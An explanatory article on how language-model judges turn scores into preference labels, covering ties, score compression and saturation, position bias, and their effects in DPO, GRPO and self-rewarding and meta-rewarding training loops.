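# Ties, score saturation and position bias in language-model judges, and what they do to preference labels

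## How does a model's verdict become a preference label?

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates a language model's answers, sometimes its own. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots and to produce training data. To produce training data, they turn the judge's verdict into a preference label, which records that one answer to a prompt (the chosen one) is better than another (the rejected one). They then train a model on thousands of these labels. People can also supply the labels, but human comparison is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to make LLM judges an accepted substitute for human labelers.

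The substitution is less reliable when two answers are close in quality. A judge that scores answers one at a time often gives both the same number, and a judge that compares them side by side may pick one because of its position in the prompt.

### Four answers, two routes

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a model produces four answers, P, Q, R and S. P recommends hot water, which can shrink wool. The other three are sound and differ in small ways. For example, R advises testing the cleaner on a hidden patch first, and Q doesn't.

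In absolute scoring, often called pointwise scoring, the judge sees the question and one answer and returns a number. Scoring answers P, Q, R and S takes four requests, which might return 4 for P and 5 for each of the others. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and two answers together and picks the better one. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), writes both methods as one function, $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate answers in the prompt and $R$ is the result. Absolute scoring has $n = 1$ and pairwise comparison has $n = 2$.

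The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues as its example. The prompt asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or C, with C for a tie. It also tells the judge to avoid position bias and to ignore the length of the answers. Even with the instruction about position, Zheng and colleagues measured a strong position bias in all three judges they tried.

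Comparing every pair of answers soon takes many requests, because $n$ answers make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers make six pairs and ten make 45. Absolute scoring needs only one request per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between two particular answers, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. For ties, the choice of scoring format may matter more than the choice of judge. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) concludes that, for a fixed way of reading off the verdict, the format determines how often answers tie almost independently of which model is the judge, though this conclusion rests on only three judges.

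### A score is one draw from a distribution

A language model judge writes a score the same way it writes any other text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that it could write next. When it reaches the score, the probabilities of the possible scores form the score distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that most work with LLM judges takes the most likely token or samples one, and ignores the rest of the distribution.

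In an invented example, a judge assigns answer Q a probability of 0.60 for a score of 5, 0.35 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 3. Taking the most likely token always gives Q a 5. Sampling gives it a 5 on 60% of requests, and two requests for the same answer return different scores slightly more than half the time. The expected score, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, is 4.55. For answer R, the probabilities are 0.90 for a 5 and 0.10 for a 4, so the expected score is 4.9. Taking the most likely token gives R a 5 too, so Q and R tie under that method even though R has the higher expected score.

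Judges often write their reasons before the score, which adds a second source of variation. The score distribution depends on all the preceding text, so sampling a different justification can change the distribution.

A judge's score for the same answer often changes from one sample to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per answer at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likelier tokens but keeps some randomness. At least one score in five differed from the most frequent score for the same answer. A pairwise verdict is also sampled from a probability distribution. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) skip the written verdict and use the probability of the token that names the first answer, which gives a number between 0 and 1 rather than only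 a winner.

### The five-point rubric

The meaning of a 4 or a 5 depends on the judge's instructions. One set that appears often in this literature comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which Meta's Llama 2 70B judged its own answers and was then trained on the resulting labels. Under its additive rubric, the judge starts at zero and adds a point for each criterion the answer meets.

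1. The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly beside the point.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question, without fully settling it.
3. It covers the basics in a useful way, whether it reads like the work of an AI assistant or like a blog post.
4. It is clearly an AI assistant's answer, direct, comprehensive and well organised, with at most slight room for improvement.
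5. It fits the question impeccably, contains nothing superfluous and shows expert knowledge.

The judge then justifies its total in up to 100 words and ends with the score. The second criterion literally describes an incomplete answer, but a complete answer must also earn that point for the addition to make sense. The criteria therefore work more like successive levels than separate checks. A decent answer about the carpet easily meets the first three, which leaves two points for telling decent answers apart.

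Yuan and colleagues chose this additive rubric after comparing it with an earlier five-point, multiple-choice prompt that described the scores as quality buckets. Before any training as a judge, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs the same way as human annotators when it used the additive rubric, but only 26.6% when it used the earlier prompt. The second figure is well below the 50% expected from random ordering, most likely because the earlier prompt produced many ties, and a tie matches neither of the two possible human orders.

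Later experiments, including those in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) and *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), reused the additive criteria almost word for word. A weakness in this rubric would affect all of them, so their results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### From scores to labels

Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt. Because the scores varied from one request to the next, they had the judge score each answer three times and took the average. They labelled the answer with the highest average as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the two averages were equal, they discarded the pair. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used seven answers per prompt and eleven judgements per answer.

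With single scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5, the rejected answer is clearly P, but the scores give no reason to choose any one of the other three. Averaging repeated scores may break the tie. If three requests about Q return 5, 4 and 5, its average drops to 4.67, and R moves ahead if it gets 5 every time. It is hard to tell from the averages alone whether that gap reflects the missing advice about the hidden patch or just chance in three draws.

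A pairwise verdict needs less conversion because it already has the form of a label. If the judge prefers R to Q, R is chosen and Q is rejected. If the verdict is a tie, neither response is labeled chosen or rejected.

Both routes discard the size of the difference, so a pair scored 5 and 4 gets the same label as a pair scored 5 and 1.

### From labels to a trained model

Training on preference labels needs some assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

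$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. These rewards are not the judge's scores. They are unknown quantities, and training estimates them from the labels. The formula also has just two outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one, so it has no place for a tie (extensions with a third outcome do exist).

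The older procedure fits a separate reward model to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does away with the separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the reward of an answer, $\hat{r}(y)$ for short, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the starting copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that training can minimise directly:

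$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference-alignment methods.

Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. This helps when the label is right, but when the judge got a pair wrong, the bad label has the most influence where the model had the order right. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so all the implicit rewards are equal and every pair has the same weight, whether the verdict came from careful judgment or chance.

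### Scores as rewards

A judge's scores can also drive training without passing through labels at all. The common method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) names the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among its later successes. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The method then computes

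$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

with $\bar{r}$ for the average reward in the group and $s$ for the standard deviation. This $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the average of the group instead, which saves memory and computation. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups had 64 answers and the rewards came from a trained reward model, but an LLM judge's score can take that place.

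For the four carpet answers, the mean is 4.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. P gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, so training pushes Q, R and S up by the same amount. If the judge had given P a 1, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation 1.73, but the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap here, much as a preference label does.

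### Ties, compression, saturation and position bias

A tie occurs when a judge gives two answers the same score or, comparing them directly, calls them equal. Q, R and S tie with one another, so three of the six pairs are tied. Ties can be this common in practice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores on prompts with four candidate answers each. In that study, 67% of all pairs tied, and two or more answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts.

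Score compression means that scores occupy a small part of the scale, so differences in quality produce small score differences or none. All four carpet scores lie between 4 and 5 on a scale that starts at 0. P loses only one point for advice that could ruin the carpet, and R's extra precaution does not raise its score.

Score saturation is compression at the top of the scale, where most answers receive the maximum score or close to it. Three of the four answers already score 5. If the answering model improves until P also scores 5, all four tie. The highest-against-lowest rule then produces no pair, and GRPO has no reward differences to train on because every reward equals the group mean. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports this kind of drift, with answers approaching the maximum score as training went on.

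In pairwise comparisons, position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose the judge sees answer Q before answer R and picks Q. An order swap repeats the question with R first, and if the judge now picks R, it has contradicted its first verdict. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 to one by Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, when the GPT-3.5 answer came first, but reversed its preference when the order changed. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

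The cautious rule in that paper counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise declares a tie. Under that rule, Q and R also tie in the pairwise comparison. A pipeline that queries the judge only once still produces a label, but whether Q or R is chosen depends on which answer came first, and the label doesn't record the order.

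## Why do absolute scores tie and bunch near the top?

Three of the four carpet answers, Q, R and S, scored 5. There are at least four ways that could happen. The scale may have too few steps to show how the answers differ. The judge sees each answer alone, and a competent answer tends to look good when there is nothing to compare it with. The judge outputs only one score from its distribution over possible scores, which hides smaller differences. Or the answers may be equally good, in which case the tie is correct. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but we can't tell from the tied scores alone which one is right.

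### Ties in about half of all pairs

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested twelve judges, three of them trained specially for judging, on 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, which has 273,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The judges read one answer at a time, wrote feedback and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The rubric reserved a 5 for flawless answers and defined a 4 as helpful and mostly truthful, but possibly lacking depth or precision.

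The researchers then checked the scores against preferences from GPT-4 rather than from people. Strict agreement counts only pairs where the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one, and lenient agreement also counts ties. The difference between the two is the share of pairs that tied, which was 42.5% for Llama 3 70B (92.6 − 50.1) and 69% for InternLM2.5 20B (85.9 − 16.9).

| Judge | Chosen answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
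|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |

Those two tie shares are the lowest and the highest among the twelve judges, and eight of the twelve gave equal scores on more than half of the pairs. Some of these ties may be right, since the dataset names a winner for every pair, even the close ones.

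But a low tie share doesn't make a good judge. Llama 3 8B tied about as often as Llama 3 70B but preferred the rejected answer more than three times as often. Its unstable scores probably explain part of this. When each answer was rated ten times, the steadiest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave the most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time, while Llama 3 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B gave it only 40 to 50% of the time. When a judge's scores for one answer vary that much, many pairs it can't tell apart will get different scores by chance.

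### Few steps, and fewer in use

Suppose that the scores of two answers are independent and that a share $p_k$ of all answers scores $k$. The chance of a tie is then

$$T = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

On a five-point scale, the tie share $T$ is lowest, at 20% of pairs, when the judge uses all five scores equally often. If 60% of answers score 5, 30% score 4 and 10% score 3, $T$ is 46%.

The inverse, $1/T$, is the number of equally common scores that would give the same tie share. It is about 2.4 for Llama 3 70B and 1.4 for InternLM2.5 20B, so their five-point scales worked like scales with one or two points. The true numbers are probably a little higher, because two answers to the same prompt often get similar scores, which produces ties that the formula leaves out.

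A longer scale helps only to the extent that the judge uses the extra scores. A ten-point version of the prompt reduced ties for all twelve judges but did not eliminate them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, even the judge that used about 20 distinct scores gave tied scores to most pairs.

### No second answer to compare with

Answer Q's weakness is that it leaves out the advice to test the cleaner on a hidden patch. A judge that reads Q alone has to think of that advice itself, while a judge that also reads R would find it there. An outright mistake, such as P's hot water, should be easier to catch without another answer for comparison.

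According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges fall back on generous ratings because most answers seem strong in isolation. The mean scores fit this explanation. On the ten-point scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8, but rejected answers scored only slightly lower, averaging between 7 and 8 with Qwen2.5 70B and Selene. Still, high averages for both answers don't prove that the lack of a comparison is the cause. Testing that would require showing the same judges the same answers together.

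*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama 3.1 8B graded essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.021 when it graded one essay at a time and 0.633 when it compared essays in pairs. The gap is large, but it comes from one small model. Kappa also falls when grades are in the right order but uniformly too high or too low, so ties may not account for all of the gap.

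### One score out of a distribution

A judge that outputs only its most likely score hides how probable that score was. If only 4 and 5 have any real probability, an answer with a 0.95 probability of a 5 ties with an answer at 0.51, because both get a 5, even though the judge was almost as likely to give the second answer a 4. An answer at 0.49 gets a 4, despite being nearly the same as the one at 0.51.

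Sampling the score makes the switch between scores less abrupt, but it adds noise. At a temperature of 0.7, answer Q's probabilities for a 5, a 4 and a 3 change from 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to about 0.67, 0.31 and 0.02. Two answers with this distribution would tie on about 55% of draws. A single sampled tie or one-point gap is therefore weak evidence about whether two answers are equal. The judge's expected score, or a small classifier trained on its internal activations, can recover some of the information that the single score leaves out.

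### A ceiling or true equality?

We need evidence beyond the tied scores to tell whether a tie reflects the judge's limits or equally good answers. If the answers are equal, people who compare them should split roughly evenly or call a tie, and no other measurement should predict the winner better than chance. If the judge has reached its ceiling, people should tend to agree on which answer is better, and the judge might pick that answer too when given both together, in each order. Another test is to damage an answer on purpose, for example by deleting a necessary step, and check whether its score falls.

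Ties are easiest to interpret when some answers are known to be wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, each with four correct and five wrong model-written solutions, and checked every solution by hand. If a judge gives a correct solution and a wrong one the same score, the tie can't mean that they are equally good.

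Four judges each scored every solution 64 times on a scale of 1 to 10. Depending on the judge, the chance that a correct solution ranked above a wrong one was between 65.8% and 71.4%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even with this many repetitions, the scores fell well short of separating correct solutions from wrong ones.

Son and colleagues also scored each solution by giving it to a model as a worked example and counting how many related problems the model then solved. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one from 71.4% to 79.6%, so the judge's scores had missed some of the differences between solutions.

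### When summaries all look perfect

Saturation is harder to interpret without known right and wrong answers. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) ran into it while looking for a cheaper model to write summaries in a commercial product. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, summarised 445 contracts and 235 screenshots from bug reports. GPT-4.1 also judged the summaries, scoring each from 1 to 10 on faithfulness to the source, completeness, understandability and hallucination, where a 10 for hallucination means that the summary invents nothing.

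The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest model averages on each axis, after conversion to a scale that ends at 1.

| Axis | Contracts | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Understandability | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Faithfulness | 0.057 | about 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.182 | about 0.13 |

Five models also summarised almost 16,000 documents from three public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents. On the original ten-point scale, no model averaged below 9.972 for hallucination on any collection. If the judge gave whole numbers, at most 2.8% of a model's summaries could have scored below 10, so any two models must have tied on at least 94% of the documents. Translating the sources and prompts for another set of screenshots into nine other languages changed little, with all the hallucination averages between 9.95 and 10.

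Averages are less informative about the other axes. Two models can have the same average and still differ on most documents. A gap of 0.057 might be reliable over 445 contracts, but the researchers gave no margins of error. Completeness didn't really saturate on the contracts, where scores ranged from 0.71 for GPT-4o to 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The summaries may have been nearly equally good on hallucination. That axis has a natural limit, because a summary can't do better than inventing nothing, and a separate check of individual facts also rated all eight models between 0.95 and 1.00 for accuracy on the contracts. The summaries differed in how much they kept. Fahimi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the people, organisations and other entities in each contract, with their attributes, and then checked which attributes survived in the summary. GPT-4o preserved 14% of them and GPT-4.1-mini 46%.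 These models also had the lowest and highest completeness scores, so the judge's scores reflected the difference on the one axis that measured it.

The summary with more attributes isn't necessarily better. A reader may want the short one, and the researchers didn't test their measure against people's preferences. They say that summaries with compressed scores may still differ in quality, but a wider spread of scores doesn't prove that they do.

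The same kind of judge can also give low scores. When five of the models had to condense several related documents into 100 words, their average scores fell from between 9.1 and 9.4 to between 4.2 and 6.8, and the hallucination scores fell by about five points. After reading 30 of the low-scoring summaries, the researchers concluded that the judge had wrongly treated omitted detail as unsupported claims. The model that most often exceeded the word limit got the highest score.

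### Compression away from the top

Scores can also bunch in the middle or near the bottom. It helps to separate how far a judge spreads its scores from where it puts them. As a rough model, let $q$ be an answer's quality on the scale that human raters use, and let the judge's score be

$$s = \text{round}(a + b\,q),$$

cut off at the ends of the scale. A value of $b$ below 1 compresses the scores, and $a$ moves all of them up or down. With $b = 0.4$, answers whose quality runs from 2 to 5 cover only 1.2 points before rounding, so they share two or three scores. Those scores may be 4 and 5, or equally well 1 and 2.

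Some judges score much higher than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding 219 points to all of a judge's scores wouldn't change their correlation with the human scores. Averaging repeated scores made the judges more consistent but no more accurate.

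Language models that grade essays often give scores near the middle of the scale. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), Google's open model Gemma graded 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test in half-point steps on a scale that ends at 5. It used almost the whole range, but 78.6% of the essays scored between 2.5 and 4. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites one earlier study in which machine marks clustered towards the middle, and another in which a model marked weak psychology essays more leniently than the instructors did and strong ones more harshly. A value of $b$ below 1 produces this pattern when the scores centre on the middle of the scale.

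*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to bunching near the top. It used 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored the same traits, as did Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Gemini's scores averaged 0.54 levels below the raters' scores, and the other judges' scores averaged about a full level below. The raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while no judge did so in more than 4.2%. The raters gave a 1 only 11 times in 3,096 ratings, but Luna gave it 376 times in 1,548.

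The judges' grades were compressed as well as low. When the human grade rose by one level, the judges' grades rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average. When one human rater's grade rose by one level, the other's rose by 0.50 on average, which is below 1 because the raters disagree. The judges were compared with the combined grade of both raters, which is less noisy than one rater's grade, so the comparison understates their compression.

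The judges may have scored low because they didn't know how many errors are normal for these students. The raters had learned this in training, but the judges had only the level descriptions and a note that level 5 means native-like facility. The description of level 3 for grammar reads only "Some errors in grammar and usage." The judges matched the human grade for 0.4 to 19% of essays on grammar, compared with 36 to 45% on cohesion, where the descriptions name visible features such as transitional words. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, since they never reworded the levels to test it. It also doesn't fit every model they tried. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier with the same instructions, came within 0.23 levels of the raters' average and gave a 4 or 5 to 10.7% of the essay traits.

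Much of the judges' inaccuracy disappeared when Rao and Callison-Burch raised every grade by one level. Luna's exact matches rose from 14.1% to 46.8% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 59.6%, while the two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch chose and tested the shift on the same essays, which inflates the result. A shift also can't break a tie, because two essays with the same grade move up together. It can create new ties at the top of the scale, where a 4 and a 5 both become a 5.

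## What happens to the scores when a model trains on its own judgements?

In self-rewarding training, one model writes the answers, scores them and learns from the resulting labels. Each round therefore changes the judge as well as the answers. If the average score rises, we can't tell from the average alone whether the answers improved or the judge became more lenient.

### The loop without a meta-judge

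Yuan and colleagues introduced this self-training loop in January 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, then ran two rounds of DPO on preference labels based on the model's own scores. The first round used 3,964 preference pairs and the second used 6,942.

The scores clustered at 4 even before the model began training on its own judgements. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as people had. They then discarded some of the many examples with a score of 4 to make the scores less lopsided.

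The model became a slightly better judge over the two DPO rounds, although neither round added judging examples. Before the first round, it ordered 78.7% of answer pairs the way people did, and after the second it ordered 81.7% that way. A perfect score was still a weak sign of quality. Before the two rounds, only 41.5% of the answers the model scored 5 were ones people had ranked best, and afterwards the figure was 43.2%. Its answers also more than doubled in average length, which may have helped them in later evaluations because model judges tend to favour long answers.

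### A model that judges its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from July 2024, provides the best-documented example of how the scores themselves change. Its researchers, at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, argued that the original loop trains a model to answer but not to judge, so any improvement in its judging is incidental. They added a meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues, then used this one model to write the answers, judge them and act as the meta-judge.

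Training ran for four rounds, with 5,000 prompts in each. With seven answers per prompt and eleven judgements per answer, each round produced up to 385,000 judgements, all on the same five-point rubric. As in the original loop, the average scores determined which answers became chosen and rejected.

The judgements also supplied their own training pairs. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose eleven scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare that answer's judgements two at a time, in both orders. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so this took up to 110 comparisons per prompt. The meta-judge received the question, the answer, the rubric and the two judgements, then wrote an explanation and picked a winner. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to give each judgement a rating. The highest-rated judgement became the chosen text and the lowest-rated became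 the rejected text.

DPO trained the model on both kinds of pairs in the first two rounds. The last two rounds used only pairs of answers.

### A length rule for close scores

To keep the answers from growing longer each round, the researchers let length settle close calls. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the top tier contains every answer that scores at least

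$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min}),$$

and the bottom tier mirrors it from $S_{\min}$ upwards. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest answer in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. The researchers set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last.

Suppose the averages for a prompt run from 4.0 to 5.0. With $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at 4.6, so a short answer averaging 4.6 is chosen over a longer answer with a perfect 5. If the averages run only from 4.8 to 5.0, the top tier starts at 4.92. The tiers narrow as the scores bunch together, so smaller gaps determine which tier an answer falls in. If all seven averages are equal, both tiers contain every answer, and the formula chooses the shortest answer over the longest. Unless the pipeline drops such prompts, their labels depend only on length.

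The rule did restrain length. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,212 characters with $\rho = 0$ and 2,003 with $\rho = 0.4$.

### Higher scores for the same model's answers

To see how the judge had changed, the researchers used answers from the seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any of this training. The seed model wrote seven answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, and judges from different stages of training scored each answer eleven times. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of training.

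This rise came from a more lenient judge rather than better answers, because the model that wrote the answers had not changed. Nobody established what these answers deserved, so we don't know whether 4.1 was the right average. But the gap between the average and the maximum fell from 0.9 points to less than 0.3, which left the judge much less room to give a better answer a higher score.

The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. The researchers saw this as useful because fractional scores can separate answers near the top of the scale. These scores appeared only there, where scores were already crowding together.

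The meta-judge changed even more between the first round and the second.

| Outcome of the meta-judge's comparisons | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement with the higher score wins | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Judgement shown first wins, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Judgement shown first wins, different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Judgement shown first wins, equal scores | 47.8% | 87.8% |

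In round 1, the meta-judge slightly favoured the judgement shown second. After one round of training, it favoured the judgement shown first, most strongly when the two scores were equal. About 40% of all comparisons involved equal scores, judging by where the overall figures fall between those for equal and different scores.

### Why the position weights didn't stop the drift

The researchers had expected position bias and tried to correct for it. Besides asking about each pair in both orders, they gave wins in the two positions different weights. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ count the wins in first and second position, the weights are

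$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1 + W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1 + W_2}.$$

With the round 2 figures, a win in first position counts for about 0.32 and a win in second position for 0.68. A judgement that wins in both orders scores 1.0 and its rival scores 0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgement comes first, each scores 0.32, so position bias mostly cancels out within the pair, but the comparison no longer separates the two judgements.

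Showing the meta-judge each pair of judgements in both orders doesn't cancel a preference for high scores. A judgement that gives a 5 beats one that gives a 4 in either order, so it gets the full weight both times. The judgement with the higher score then tends to become the chosen text, and DPO makes the model more likely to write such judgements. Selecting the answer with the most varied scores probably strengthens this effect, because the meta-judge then compares judgements whose scores differ the most.

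Suppose the eleven judgements of the carpet answer Q include six 5s and five 4s. A careful meta-judge might prefer a 4 whose explanation mentions the missing advice about a hidden patch. A meta-judge that picks the higher score 97.7% of the time will almost always choose a 5, regardless of the explanations. After training on enough such pairs, the model gives Q a 5 more often and rarely gives it the 4 that would have separated it from R.

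The weights also corrected only the training data. No part of the loop trained the meta-judge to ignore position or score. Its behaviour changed as a side effect, because the same model was also trained to write answers and judgements. Training a model to write generous judgements could plausibly make it prefer them too, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The researchers acknowledged that position bias persisted and hindered further improvement in the third round. They also wrote that the judge's rising scores sped up saturation and made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

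### How often did the answers tie?

The paper gives no tie rates, but some simple arithmetic recovers them. The researchers had the seed model write pairs of answers and kept 170 pairs on which GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders. They then measured how often each judge's average scores agreed with GPT-4. One figure, $A$, counts a tie as half an agreement. The other, $a$, leaves ties out. If $t$ is the share of ties, then $A = (1-t)\,a + 0.5\,t$, and so

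$$t = \frac{a - A}{a - 0.5}.$$

After the first round, $a$ was 57.23% and $A$ was 56.54%, which gives a tie share of about 10%. The table shows the tie share, calculated the same way, for the other rounds and for a run without a meta-judge. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Stage | With meta-judge | Without meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 17% | 17% |
| After round 1 | 10% | 18% |
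| After round 2 | 23% | 22% |
| After round 3 | 23% | 4% |
| After round 4 | 22% | 5% |

The published percentages fit whole numbers of tied pairs out of 168, not 170, so they were probably calculated correctly. The sample is small, however, and the rise from 10% to 23% amounts to 23 pairs. The shares are also unsteady, since ties in the run without a meta-judge fell from 22% to 4% between two rounds even though the judge was not trained. The higher tie rate with a meta-judge in the last two rounds is consistent with score saturation, but the comparison rests on one run of each kind.

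In a second test in the same paper, the judges scored human-written answers that people had ranked. The same calculation gives a tie share of about 35% after the first round with a meta-judge, 9% after the second and 12 to 13% after that. Ties became less common on these answers while they became more common on the seed model's answers, so a judge that scores more generously doesn't necessarily tie more often on every kind of answer.

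All of these ties are between averages of eleven scores. Two averages are most likely to tie exactly when nearly all the scores for both answers are the same, so single scores would almost certainly have tied more often.

It is also unclear whether the judge got better or worse at ordering answers. Counting ties as half, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% for the seed model to 57.4% after round 4, but a sample of this size has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Its agreement with people rose from 62.8% for the seed model to 66.6% after round 2, then fell to 63.0% after round 4.

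The clearest gain came when each judge picked its own best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. Excluding ties, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.0% for the seed model to 79.3% after round 4. It also reached 78.4% in the run without a meta-judge, so the meta-judge accounts for little of the gain.

### The answers kept winning more comparisons

The answers kept improving on the usual benchmarks despite the saturation. In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% for the seed model to 35.5% after the third round and 39.4% after the fourth. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%.

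Both benchmarks use a model as the judge, and GPT-4 may share some of the preferences that the training reinforced. The length correction addresses only one of these, the preference for longer answers. Human comparisons would be more convincing, but the gains are large enough that they probably reflect some real improvement.

A lenient judge could still be useful partly because of how the labels were built. The loop only has to pick one answer near the top and one near the bottom of seven, not order every pair. Even if 23% of random pairs tie, all seven answers will rarely have the same average score.

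The meta-judge's contribution is less certain. The run without it reached a length-corrected 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, about four points below the run with it, and 27.3% on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points. Some of the four points may come from the length rule, which also differed between the runs. The run without a meta-judge kept $\rho$ at 0 for three rounds and used 0.1 in the fourth, while the other run moved to 0.32 in the second round and ended at 0.4.

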